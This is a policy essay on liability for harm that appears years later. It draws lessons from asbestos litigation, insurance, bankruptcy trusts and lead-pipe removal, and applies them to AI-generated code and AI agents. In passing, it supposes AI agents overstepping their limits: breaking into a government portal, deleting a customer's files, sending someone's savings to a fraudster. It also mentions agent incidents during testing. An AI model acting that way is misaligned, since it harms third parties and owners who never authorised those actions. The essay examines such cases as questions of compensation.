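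In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld a verdict against makers of asbestos insulation, who had given no warnings before the 1960s. The court ruled that a manufacturer must know its product as well as an expert would, test it, and warn users of its dangers. The ruling showed other workers' lawyers how to sue manufacturers instead of employers, whom workers' compensation laws largely protected. By 2002, about 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims in the United States, according to the research organisation RAND.

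Such claims are possible only if the time limit does not expire before the worker falls ill. Under the discovery rule, the limit starts running when victims know, or reasonably should know, of the injury and often its cause. The US Supreme Court applied this idea in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949) to a railway fireman who had breathed silica dust for about 30 years. If each breath had started a separate three-year limit, most of his claim would have expired before he knew he was ill.

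A fixed cut-off, which American lawyers call a statute of repose, ends claims after a set number of years, even if nobody could have discovered the harm by then. Texas, for example, bars most product claims 15 years after the sale, with an exception for some diseases that develop slowly. Cut-offs let companies close their accounts and spare courts from judging decisions that nobody remembers. They also remove the reason to prevent harm that will come after the deadline. A cut-off of 25 years from the date of sale would have barred Borel from suing over anything sold before late 1944, which would have excluded his first eight years of exposure.

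Most software claims need much less time. Most of the flaws Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted less than ten years, so a discovery rule with a ten-year cut-off would probably cover most flaws that cause harm, but not the oldest.

### Losses that courts do not compensate

The economic loss rule bars most negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the companies operating four oil tankers sued the maker of their faulty turbines. The turbines had damaged only themselves, so the US Supreme Court ruled that the operators had to rely on their contracts. Courts want buyers and sellers to divide such risks by agreement, and they fear that one mistake could otherwise bring claims from everyone who lost business because of it. States differ on the exceptions, but the rule is a serious obstacle when a software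 failure costs money without injuring anyone or damaging other property.

Software contracts usually let customers recover little when the software causes a loss. Open-source licences typically supply code "as is" with no warranty, and many commercial licences limit damages to what the customer paid. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company used bidding software with a bug and submitted a bid $1.95 million too low. The software company already knew of the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. Washington State's supreme court still enforced the licence, which limited damages to the price of the software.

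The clinic agreed to the software company's licence, so it may recover only the fees it paid. The licence does not normally bind the patients, who never agreed to it. But many of them have lost only money or time, or so far face only a higher risk of fraud, and courts often reject claims for these harms. A hidden flaw can therefore cause $20 million of harm while the company that wrote it owes very little, even if the company is solvent and everyone harmed can prove what happened.

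### What the new EU directive reaches

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes several of these obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving negligence, and no contract can exclude or limit that right. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into its own product is liable if a defect in the code causes harm.

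Two provisions are especially useful for hidden flaws. A company stays liable for a defect caused by a missing security update, as long as it was able to supply one. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the company's liability either, so a software company could not reduce a claim by blaming the attacker. Companies can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. That defence would not help with SQL injection, which programmers have understood since the late 1990s.

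The directive still covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Only people can claim, not companies.

| Late harm from a software defect | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A heating controller starts a house fire after 8 years | Yes | Property damage within the time limit |
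| An attacker destroys family photos on a home storage device after 6 years | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| An attacker copies patients' records after 3 years | Mostly no | Copying does not destroy or corrupt data, though resulting psychological illness could qualify |
| An agent sends someone's savings to a fraudster | Probably not | Financial loss without any of the listed damage |
| A company loses sales when its ordering system fails | No | Companies cannot claim |
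| A device sold in December 2026 damages a home when its 32-bit clock runs out in January 2038 | No | The claim expired in December 2036 |

The directive therefore mostly does not cover stolen data. Patients can still bring claims under EU data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged. Those claims are normally against the clinic and the companies that handle its data, not a company that only sold it the software.

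A victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation also ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the victim has already sued. The ten-year limit extends to 25 years when the victim could not sue earlier because of "the latency of a personal injury". The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes these as cases where medical evidence shows that symptoms are slow to emerge.

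The 25-year limit suits neither asbestos nor software well. Mesothelioma usually appears more than 25 years after exposure, so most such claims would come too late. A software flaw usually takes a long time to cause an injury, but the injury then appears at once. If a medical device injures a patient when its clock fails in 2038, the symptoms are not slow to emerge, so the ten-year limit probably applies under the directive's wording.

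Updates also make the ten-year period uncertain. It restarts after a "substantial modification", such as one that gives the product an unforeseen new function and increases the risk, but a small update may not qualify. If a routine update introduces a flaw nine years after the original release, a victim might have only one year left to sue. Courts could avoid this by treating each version as a new product, but the directive does not clearly require it.

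It is also unclear whether the developer of a coding model is liable for the code the model writes. The company that sells the finished program is plainly a manufacturer. The model is software too, but the program contains the model's output, not the model. A court would have to decide whether that output is a component for which the model's developer is responsible.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents with AI agents, including some during testing. Product liability law may not cover incidents during testing, because a company can defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. A company testing an agent in an American laboratory could easily show this.

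The directive does little about insolvency. When the liable companies have failed, it allows member states to pay victims through compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but does not require them to set up such schemes.

### Bills in the United States

The United States has no federal law that makes AI developers liable for late harm from their models, so victims depend mainly on state law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would create a federal product liability framework for AI. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

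The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act goes further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It is not law, it has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. When its sponsors announced the outline in November, they emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

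The SAFE AI Act's liability clause seems to fit agents better than AI-generated code. An agent that breaks into a government portal takes an action against a third party. But if a model writes an unsafe query for a programmer and a criminal exploits it three years later, the criminal takes that action, not the model, at least in the ordinary sense. Unless the final text covers harm from a model's output, the clause could leave out most of the latent harm from code.

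Other proposals would limit developers' liability. The RISE Act of 2025 offered developers protection from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models, according to VentureBeat. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for the most serious harms if they published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. California left liability out of its 2025 law on frontier AI, which relies on published safety plans and penalties, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Published safety plans do not compensate people who are harmed, and protecting developers from lawsuits removes the main advantage of liability, which is that companies must pay even for harms that regulators did not foresee.

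Two model state bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, deal more directly with delay and contracts. The strict liability bill would give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury, and would ban liability waivers. The product liability bill would cancel contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability to another business, so a large developer could not make the two-person company bear all the risk. This matters when harm arrives late, because longer time limits alone would do little for victims if the only company they could sue had already closed.

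### How old insurance policies came to pay for asbestos

Asbestos victims often benefited from insurance that companies had bought decades earlier. The usual general liability policy was an "occurrence" policy, which covers injuries that happen during the policy year, no matter when the claim is filed. A policy from 1960 could pay a claim filed in 1985. Insurers had not expected this long-tail liability when they priced the policies.

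Insurers disagreed about which year's policy should pay for asbestos claims. Some argued for the years when the worker inhaled the fibres, others for the year when the disease appeared. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the injury continued from the first exposure until the disease appeared. Every policy in force during that time applied, and the manufacturer could choose one to cover a claim in full, up to that policy's limit. Other courts chose different rules, but decisions like this gave companies access to many years of cover. A manufacturer with twenty annual policies of $1 million might have up to $20 million for all its claimants, even if its factories were worth far less. Lawyers began searching archives for forgotten policies.

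A.M. Best, which rates insurers, estimates that American insurers will eventually lose about $100 billion on asbestos. Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion on its business from 1988 to 1992, much of it from asbestos and pollution claims on old American policies. Many of the private investors who backed Lloyd's had unlimited liability, and some lost their homes.

From the mid-1980s, insurers excluded asbestos from new policies, and in 1986 the standard American general liability policy gained a broad pollution exclusion. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, written in 1987, reports that pollution insurance became so scarce that the government abandoned work on rules requiring producers of hazardous waste to show that they could pay for damage. Compulsory insurance for AI could fail for the same reason if nobody will sell the cover.

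Insurers also sold more "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Most cyber policies and most professional liability policies for software companies now work this way. Suppose a software company sells the unsafe query in 2026, then closes in 2028 and stops paying premiums. If a criminal uses the query in 2029, the 2026 policy does not pay, even though the company was insured when it made the mistake. The company could have bought extra cover for later claims, but a failing company has little reason to. The clinic's patients probably could not draw on the company's old policies, whereas asbestos victims could do so after a manufacturer failed.

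### The AI exclusions of 2026

Some insurers have prepared exclusions for AI before large losses have appeared. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. This exclusion removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI.

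It is unclear how widely insurers use these exclusions. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG replied that it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. A regulatory filing lets an insurer offer an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it in their policies. That would take a count of policies in force, which insurers do not have to publish. Meanwhile, some insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI mistakes.

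The exclusions also differ in how clearly they apply to agents. Berkley's almost certainly applies, because an agent's work is a use of AI. Verisk's is less clear, because it defines generative AI by its ability to create content or responses. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the insurer can argue that the agent runs on a model that generates text, including the command that deleted them. The policyholder can respond that the loss was caused by an action rather than by content. American courts usually interpret an unclear exclusion in the policyholder's favour, but they have not yet settled this question.

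Verisk's exclusions may change little for stolen data. Electronic data has not counted as tangible property under standard general liability policies since 2001, and many of these policies have excluded data breaches since 2014. An AI exclusion would matter more in a cyber or professional policy, which a clinic or software company expects to cover such a theft. It would also matter in a general liability policy if faulty code caused a fire or injured a patient.

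An exclusion for AI can also give companies a reason to hide how they wrote their code. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and it can refuse payment if the company's own signed records show that a model wrote the unsafe code. Without such records, the insurer may be unable to prove that AI was involved, and may have to pay. Insurers could avoid this by covering AI-generated code only if the company keeps provenance records, which would also help them set premiums.

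## Trust funds for future victims

When a company's assets and insurance can't cover everyone it has harmed, the people who fall ill first may take all the money. A trust fund can prevent this by paying each person only part of their claim, which leaves something for those who fall ill later. American asbestos trusts now work this way, although many pay very little. A fund for harm from AI-generated code or agents would be harder to run, because nobody has the data to estimate how many claims it would receive.

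Suppose a company has $100 million left, and its product will cause 1,000 cancers over forty years, with damages of $200,000 each. If courts award full damages, the first 500 awards will use up the money and the remaining victims will receive nothing. Ordinary bankruptcy doesn't solve this problem because it divides the assets among people who already have claims, and a worker who is still healthy doesn't have one yet.

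### Johns-Manville and the first trust

Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits it expected, although its accounts still showed about $1.1 billion more in assets than in debts. The filing stopped all suits against the company. By the time the company left bankruptcy six years later, its asbestos liabilities had moved to the new Manville Personal Injury Settlement Trust, which received insurance payouts and a majority of the company's shares. In return, a court order called a channeling injunction barred all present and future asbestos victims from suing the company and sent their claims to the trust instead.

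RAND's *Asbestos Bankruptcy Trusts* (2010), a study partly funded by asbestos defendants and insurers, puts the trust's assets at about $2.5 billion. Lederer (2005), the trust's finance chief, told the US Senate in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* that they were worth about $2.2 billion.

The trust planned to pay every claim in full, in order of arrival. The bankruptcy plan was based on an estimate of 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, but more than 100,000 arrived within 12 months. Some claimants had been waiting since 1982, and law firms found others by screening large numbers of workers. In 1990 a court declared that the trust could not pay everyone in full. Most payments then stopped until 1995, when a new plan set them at 10% of each claim's value. The trust cut this to 5% in 2001, and in late 2024 it was paying 5.1%. A separate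 Manville trust for owners of buildings containing asbestos also ran short of money, and by March 1991 it was preparing to suspend operations (Education Week, 1991).

The forecasts were much better for cancer than for other conditions. In 1983 Alexander Walker predicted 45,000 claims by 2009, with a rough upper limit of 120,000. He also warned that the total could pass 600,000 if people with only slight changes on their x-rays filed claims. According to Lederer, about 573,000 people without cancer did file. The planners therefore had a nearly correct forecast but treated it as too extreme to use.

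Cancer claims mostly follow past exposure, which researchers can model. Other claims also depend on screening, lawyers and the trust's own rules. In 2001, after 13 years of claims, the trust's consultants still put the number of future claims through 2049 anywhere from 748,000 to 2,685,000. Creating a fund can also increase the number of claims. The actuary Biggs (2003) raised her forecast of mesothelioma claims for a proposed national fund partly because filing a claim with the fund would be easier than going to court.

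### How section 524(g) works

In 1994 Congress wrote the Manville model, including the later repairs, into section 524(g) of the US Bankruptcy Code. A company that wants the same protection goes through these steps:

1. It files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets it keep operating while all suits against it stop.
2. The court appoints a future claimants' representative to act for people who have not yet claimed, most of whom don't know that they will fall ill.
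3. The company negotiates a plan with its creditors, and at least 75% of the current asbestos claimants who vote must approve it.
4. The company funds the trust with cash, shares or rights to insurance money. The trust must be entitled to a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a subsidiary, so future victims benefit if the business does well.
5. The courts approve the plan and issue the channeling injunction.

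RAND found that these cases took an average of 3.9 years from filing to approval.

The future claimants' representative has no vote on the plan, even though the plan's longest-lasting effects are on people who are not yet ill. Once the trust is running, it needs consent for major changes, such as a higher payment percentage, from both the representative and a committee for current claimants. That committee often consists of lawyers from the firms with the most claims. One law firm had a role at 15 of the 26 large trusts in RAND's study. Courts receive annual reports, but otherwise the trusts operate without judicial or federal oversight, according to GAO.

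Each trust publishes a list of diseases with a value for each, and mesothelioma has the highest. A claimant submits a diagnosis and evidence of having worked with or around the company's asbestos. If both meet the trust's criteria, the claim receives the listed value. The claimant does not have to prove whose fibres caused the disease. Claimants who think their case is worth more can ask for individual review, but they do so in only 2–3% of claims. Many trusts also reserve most of each year's money for the severe diseases, so that a large number of mild claims can't use it up.

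### The payment percentage

Few trusts can afford the listed values. They pay a fraction of each claim, called the payment percentage:

payment percentage = assets ÷ total value of present and expected claims

Assets here include expected investment income, minus running costs. The rules of the Celotex Trust (2021), for example, require trustees to reconsider the percentage at least every two years.

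If the company has $100 million and 1,000 expected claims of $200,000 each, the claims total $200 million. Ignoring investment income and costs, the trust can pay 50% of each claim, or $100,000 per person. After paying 200 people, it has $80 million left and expects 800 more claims. If a new forecast then doubles the remaining claims to 1,600, they total $320 million, so the percentage falls to 25% and each remaining person receives $50,000, half as much as the first 200. With an accurate forecast from the start, all 1,800 people would have received about $55,600. If the trust had noticed the error only after paying 500 people, the other 1,300 would have received about $38,500 each.

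A trust can correct an underpayment more easily than an overpayment. When it raises its payment percentage, it usually sends extra money to people it has already paid, but it can't realistically recover money from people it paid too much. This is a good reason to start with a low percentage, but a claimant with mesothelioma may die before the extra money arrives.

The payment percentage alone can mislead, because a trust can also change the listed values that the percentage applies to. Manville's payment percentage halved between the 1995 and 2002 plans, but its listed value for mesothelioma rose from $200,000 to $350,000. The payment therefore fell only from $20,000 to $17,500.

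### What the trusts have paid

GAO counted 60 trusts by 2011, with about $37 billion in assets. The $37 billion seems to be what the trusts started with, because GAO also describes $18 billion as about half of their initial assets. From 1988 through 2010, the trusts paid about 3.3 million claims worth $17.5 billion, or roughly $5,300 per claim. One worker can claim from several trusts, so the number of people paid is smaller, and outsiders can't calculate it from the trusts' published reports.

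RAND found that trusts paid a median of 25% of a claim's listed value, with a range from 1.1% to 100%. For mesothelioma, the median listed value was $126,000, but the median payment was $27,000. Lawyers typically take about a quarter of the payment. At ten trusts that published a breakdown for 2007 and 2008, people without cancer made 86% of the paid claims and received 37% of the money.

The trusts are cheap to run. About 95% of their spending in 2008 went to claimants, compared with 69% of what defendants and insurers had spent on asbestos lawsuits. Both shares include money that claimants then paid their own lawyers, and the 95% leaves out the cost of the bankruptcy that created each trust. Trusts probably still waste less money than lawsuits do on arguing individual cases.

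More recent totals are less reliable. The consultancy Bates White estimated in 2013 that trusts had paid over $15 billion from 2006 to 2012 and had more than $18 billion left. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents claimants, says over $30 billion is available now, but it gives no source and the figure may be old. The firm also reports that the Manville trust had paid over $5 billion to more than one million claimants by 2026. That trust still held about $558 million in late 2024. It has lasted decades longer than first forecast, but only by paying about a twentieth of each claim.

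### Secrecy and double claiming

Solvent companies complain that trusts help claimants collect twice for the same illness. A man with mesothelioma might tell a jury that one company's gaskets caused it, then tell several trusts that he worked with their companies' insulation. Shelley, Cohn and Arnold argued in 2008 that many trusts deliberately made such claims hard to discover, and that double payments also threatened the money for future victims. Of the 52 sets of trust rules GAO reviewed, 33 had sections on keeping claimants' information confidential.

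Claimants' lawyers reply that a worker exposed to ten companies' asbestos has a valid claim against all ten. Each trust pays only for its own company's share of the harm, usually at a steep discount, so several payments may still add up to less than the full loss. The lawyers add that defendants can already subpoena trust records, while general disclosure would expose private medical histories.

Both sides have a point, because claimants can legitimately file with several trusts but should not hide an exposure from a court. In 2014 a bankruptcy judge in North Carolina found that claimants' lawyers had withheld evidence of other exposures in all 15 cases that the gasket maker Garlock was able to examine in depth. Garlock had chosen the cases, so they don't show how common the practice was. The trusts' own audits don't show this either. One trust had an outside doctor check x-rays from a random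 sample of claims and found every claim supported, but trusts generally don't compare a claimant's work history with those submitted to other trusts.

Asbestos trusts' claims records may soon be gone. In January 2025 several trusts announced that they would destroy most claims data after one year (Justia, *Delaware Court of Chancery Opinion Summaries*). Johnson & Johnson, Dow and other companies sued to stop them. Their lawyer called the data critical to the defence of thousands of cases (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Asbestos Claims Data Retention Probed by Top Delaware Court*). The trusts answered that the companies wanted an indefinite hold on the private files of more than 1.1 million victims (Rutz, 2026, *Asbestos Trusts Fight Data Preservation Suit In Delaware*). The Delaware Supreme Court sided with the trusts, ruling that the companies had not identified a specific enough claim that needed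 the data (Mealey's, 2026, *Delaware High Court Allows Asbestos Trusts To Implement Document Retention Policies*). The court refused to reconsider in August 2026.

Trusts could protect privacy by removing only names and medical details from their records. Deleting everything also destroys some of the best evidence of how claims for a latent harm arrive over time, which anyone designing another fund would want.

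### Solvent companies that use bankruptcy

Section 524(g) was a response to companies that owed more than they could pay, but some companies have used it while keeping a healthy business out of bankruptcy. Texas law lets a company split in two, so that one part keeps the business and the other takes the asbestos claims and files for bankruptcy. Georgia-Pacific, which makes building products and paper, split this way in 2017, and Bestwall, the company left with the asbestos claims, filed for bankruptcy in North Carolina. This maneuver, called the "Texas two-step", has frozen thousands of lawsuits (Weston, 2026, *The asbestos Texas two-step*). In August 2026 a judge refused to appoint an independent trustee for Bestwall. Some victims had hoped a trustee would speed up a stalled settlement (Weston, *North Carolina corporate legal battle takes significant turn for families*).

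A trust may treat victims more equally than juries do once it exists, as companies like Georgia-Pacific argue. But people with mesothelioma can't wait nine years for one, and the delay gives the company a strong bargaining position. A large AI developer could try the same manoeuvre if the law allowed it to move its liabilities to a new company.

### Failed attempts at a national settlement

Lawyers also tried to settle future asbestos claims without bankruptcy. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement between 20 companies and everyone exposed to their asbestos who had not yet sued. The same representatives had negotiated for people who were already ill and people who might never become ill. Those who were ill wanted generous payments at once, while the others needed money that would last and keep up with inflation, which the settlement did not provide.

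Two years later, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard*, the court rejected a $1.5 billion settlement that no victim could opt out of. Its supporters argued that the money was limited, as in a bankruptcy. But Fibreboard would have contributed only $500,000 of its own money and kept nearly all of its value of about $235 million. The court ruled that the parties could not create a limited fund just by agreeing on its size.

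In both cases the justices suggested that Congress was better placed to create a national solution. The most ambitious bill, the FAIR Act, would have replaced asbestos lawsuits with a $140 billion fund, financed by companies and insurers over about thirty years. The Congressional Budget Office expected valid claims of $120–150 billion, before borrowing and running costs, so the fund could easily have run short. Companies disputed how much each should pay, and some senators feared taxpayers would have to cover the gap. In February 2006, the bill fell just short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

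### Publicly run funds

Public funds can draw on taxes, but they are safer than a private trust only if politicians keep those taxes in place. Congress created Superfund in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste sites, including those whose polluters had disappeared or could not pay. Taxes on oil and chemicals supplied much of the money until they lapsed at the end of 1995. The fund's balance then fell from almost $5 billion to under $200 million in about a decade, and general taxpayers took over most of the cost. Congress did not restore the chemical tax until July 2022 and the oil tax until January 2023.

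The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays miners disabled by coal dust when no solvent employer is responsible. It is financed by a tax on each ton of coal, so the money comes from the industry that caused the disease, but current production has to cover harm from past mining. The fund has borrowed from the Treasury for most of its history and owed more than $4 billion by 2019. Falling coal production adds to the debt, as do bankruptcies of coal companies that insured themselves with too little collateral. A levy on AI would have a growing base for now, but it would face the same problems if Doctorow is right that most AI companies will fail.

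The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has the opposite problem, a surplus of several billion dollars. Buyers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme normally presumes the vaccine caused it. The tax works well because doses are easy to count, serious injuries are rare, and most appear within days or weeks, none of which would be true of hidden software flaws.

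The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund pays people who became ill from the dust and smoke of the 2001 attacks. It had decided 225 injury claims by 2013 and 20,333 by 2018, according to VCF (2026). In February 2019 its administrator cut awards on pending claims by half and on later ones by 70%, because the money was running out. Congress removed the limit on funding that July. The Manville trust's forecast failed in much the same way, but the trust had nobody to replenish its money.

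### What an AI fund would pay for

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a fund for harm caused by robots, and suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers that paid into it. Tran looks at what an international AI fund could borrow from compensation schemes for vaccines and nuclear power, but doesn't propose a specific design. During the COVID-19 pandemic, schemes run with Covax and the World Health Organization paid for vaccine injuries without proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. Tran finds wide academic support for no-fault payments for AI harm, but much less for funding them publicly, because governments could pay for the losses while AI companies keep the profits.

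Any fund would first have to define a claim. An asbestos trust can ask for a diagnosis and a work history. The 40,000 patients whose records a criminal copied from the clinic would instead have to prove that their records were in the system and that the criminal got in through a hidden flaw. The fund could then pay a fixed sum, and more to anyone who showed they had lost money to fraud. At $500 each, the patients' claims would total $20 million.

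Paying only for flaws in AI-generated code would recreate the problem of lost traces, since many patients could not show whether AI wrote the query. A simpler rule would cover the flaw whoever wrote it, but only when the responsible company has failed and its insurance does not pay. The black lung fund has a similar limit. Without one, the new fund would pay for the mistakes of solvent companies and give them less reason to prevent further mistakes. Claims involving agents need a somewhat different test, such as a recorded action that the agent's owner had not authorised and a loss that resulted from it.

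### Who would pay in

Large AI developers are the obvious companies to pay into a fund because they are few and have money. But a levy on the amount of code their models generate would charge as much for a line of code in a harmless game as for one in a hospital's records system. It would also miss code from models that people download and run themselves. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable, but Tran doubts this would work well for AI, where the company closest to the harm may be a small start-up.

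A levy on each sensitive record that a system holds would match the risk more closely. At 10 cents per record a year, the clinic would pay $4,000. This would cover $500 payments as long as no more than one record in 5,000 led to a valid claim each year. If the rate were one in 1,000, the fund could pay only 20% of each claim. However, a regulator would have to collect the levy from thousands of organisations, and careful ones would pay as much as careless ones unless they got a discount for passing inspections. AI developers should still contribute if they want a limit on their liability in return.

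### Setting a price without loss data

The 10 cents is a guess. No one can currently make a good estimate, because there are no public figures for how many people lose money through hidden flaws in software whose makers have since gone out of business. The Manville trust's consultants had hundreds of thousands of past claims to work from, and their high forecast was still 3.6 times their low one. Software claims could also arrive all at once, as the attack on 395 organisations through one print-management product suggests. A fund that paid such claims in full and in order of arrival could run out of money within a week.

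American nuclear law offers a way to raise money without predicting how many accidents will happen. Tran describes how the original 1957 Price-Anderson Act combined private insurance with a government guarantee. Since 1975, operators have also had to share the cost of a large accident after it happens. They now carry $500 million of insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, the industry pays up to about $158 million per reactor.

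Collecting money after an accident works for reactor operators because they are few, licensed and unlikely to disappear. That is nearly true of the largest AI developers, but not of a two-person company that sold a program to a clinic. A workable fund would therefore collect a small levy from every covered organisation each year and keep the right to charge the largest developers more after a disaster. It could pay a low percentage of each claim's value at first, then top up those payments as claims data came in. Its claims forecasts would improve faster than the Manville trust's did, because software flaws usually come to light much sooner than mesothelioma. For that to happen, the fund would have to keep and publish anonymised claims data from its first year.

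## Removing asbestos and lead already in place

A trust fund pays people who fall ill but leaves the asbestos or lead where it is. Lead pipes meet the seventh condition, that removal costs far more than prevention would have. A lead service line is the pipe between the water main and a building. Replacing one usually costs $8,000–15,000, according to an estimate quoted in *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and much of that pays for digging. Laying iron pipe instead of lead in the first place would have needed no extra digging, and iron was often cheaper, though it wore out sooner.

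Asbestos is also expensive to remove, but owners can often leave it safely in place for decades. Dealing with it therefore costs less than removing all of it would.

### Four duties

A law can require a property owner to inspect for a hazard, tell others about it, manage it in place, or remove it. Managing asbestos in place means sealing or covering it, checking its condition, and keeping builders from drilling into it. Legislators have often imposed only the cheaper duties.

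| Law | Inspect | Tell others | Manage in place | Remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asbestos in US schools (1986) | Yes | Staff, parents and maintenance workers | Yes | Only if milder measures are not enough |
| Asbestos in British non-domestic buildings (2004) | Yes | Anyone who might disturb it | Yes | Only if milder measures are not enough |
| Lead paint in US private housing (1992) | No | Buyers and tenants | No | No |
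| Lead pipes in US water systems (2024) | Yes | Customers and the public | Corrosion treatment where needed | Yes, mostly by 2037 |

### When removal makes things worse

Removing sealed asbestos carelessly can fill a building with fibres, and removing lead paint carries a similar risk. In 1991 Yona Amitai and colleagues published a study of 114 children with lead poisoning in Massachusetts whose homes were being stripped of lead paint. During the work, the children's average blood lead rose from about 36 micrograms per decilitre to 42. The rise was largest where workers burned the paint off with torches, while levels fell slightly where they covered or replaced the painted surfaces. Among 59 children followed for longer, the average was about 26 some eight months later, so the work probably helped in the end.

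Lead pipes also shed more lead when disturbed. Even ground tremors from nearby construction can cause this, according to *LCRI Questions and Answers*, a guide to the 2024 rule. Replacing only part of a pipe can temporarily raise lead levels, the Environmental Policy Innovation Center notes in *EPA Is Right To Defend the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements*. Washington, DC, partially replaced thousands of pipes during the 2000s. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later found that children in those homes were about three times as likely to have high blood lead as children whose homes had never had a lead pipe.

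### Asbestos in American schools

The Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act of 1986 required schools to have accredited inspectors look for asbestos and reinspect every three years. Schools also had to write a management plan and tell parents and staff about it every year. They had to repair, enclose or otherwise deal with damaged asbestos, but could leave undamaged material alone. EPA expected the law to cost about $3 billion over thirty years for roughly 107,000 schools, or nearly $30,000 each. Many schools could not finish their plans by the October 1988 deadline, so Congress gave them until May 1989.

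Many owners removed asbestos that was in good condition anyway, partly because they feared lawsuits and worried parents. By 1990 the EPA was telling them that removal was often not the best choice, and that a bad removal could make a safe building dangerous. In 1991, a panel convened by the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded by government and industry, estimated that a child who spent their school years in a building with typical asbestos levels had a lifetime cancer risk of about 6 in a million from that exposure.

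Suppose it costs $1 million to remove the asbestos from a school with 1,000 pupils, each of whom stays for 13 years. Over 39 years, 3,000 children attend, and the removal prevents 0.018 deaths among them, at a cost of about $56 million per death prevented. The asbestos cement pipe ban that the Fifth Circuit rejected had a similar cost per life saved. The calculation leaves out caretakers and builders, who are at greater risk because they cut into the material, but a good management plan can protect them at a much lower cost. The owner will still have to pay for removal before demolishing the building, so managing the asbestos postpones some of the expense.

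A management plan depends on accurate inspection. In August 1993 New York City discovered that asbestos inspections in its schools had been unreliable, and it delayed the new term by 11 days for about a million pupils while crews reinspected the buildings. Federal enforcement has also been weak. EPA's inspector general reported in 2018 that five of the agency's ten regional offices inspected schools for asbestos only after a tip or complaint. The school law and the rules on workplaces and demolition still apply to asbestos already in place, so Gelman overstates the gap by describing it as unregulated even after the November 2026 ruling on new uses.

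### The British duty to manage

Since May 2004, whoever is responsible for maintaining a non-domestic building in Britain has had to take reasonable steps to find any asbestos, record where it is, and manage the risk. They must presume that a material contains asbestos unless they have strong evidence that it does not, so they gain little by not looking. The duty also covers the shared parts of blocks of flats, such as corridors, but not the inside of people's homes.

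The duty to tell others matters most for electricians, plumbers and joiners, who may drill into a wall without knowing what is in it if, for example, the record stays in the head teacher's office.

Inspections suggest that most schools comply but a substantial minority do not. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the duty, inspected 164 schools outside local authority control in 2010–11 and took formal enforcement action against 28 of them (17%). In 2013–14 it inspected 153 such schools and took action against 20 (13%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

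Two trade bodies found less reassuring evidence when they compiled surveys of about 128,000 buildings over six months in 2021 and 2022. Surveyors found asbestos in 78% of the buildings, and 71% of the asbestos items had some damage. The 78% figure is probably too high for buildings in general, because owners often order a survey when they suspect asbestos or plan building work. Some of the damage may be slight. Still, surveyors should not find damage this often if management in place were working well.

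In 2022 a House of Commons committee proposed removing all asbestos from non-domestic buildings within 40 years and setting up a central register of where it is. The government rejected the deadline, arguing that removal could expose more people than leaving asbestos in good condition where it is. That is a reasonable objection to a single deadline for every building but a poor one to a register, which would not disturb any asbestos and would show which buildings need work first.

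### Lead paint and children as detectors

In 1992 Congress passed a law requiring sellers and landlords of most homes built before 1978 to disclose any lead paint they know about. They must hand over existing test reports and an official leaflet, and sellers must give buyers ten days to arrange an inspection. The law does not require owners to test for lead or repair anything. This gives them a reason not to test, since a landlord who finds lead has to tell every future tenant.

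Health departments have instead found many dangerous homes only after a child was poisoned. A doctor tests a child's blood, and if the lead level is high, an inspector visits the home and may order repairs. The CDC lowered the level it treats as high from 10 micrograms per decilitre in 1991 to 3.5 in 2021, but many local authorities inspect homes only at higher levels.

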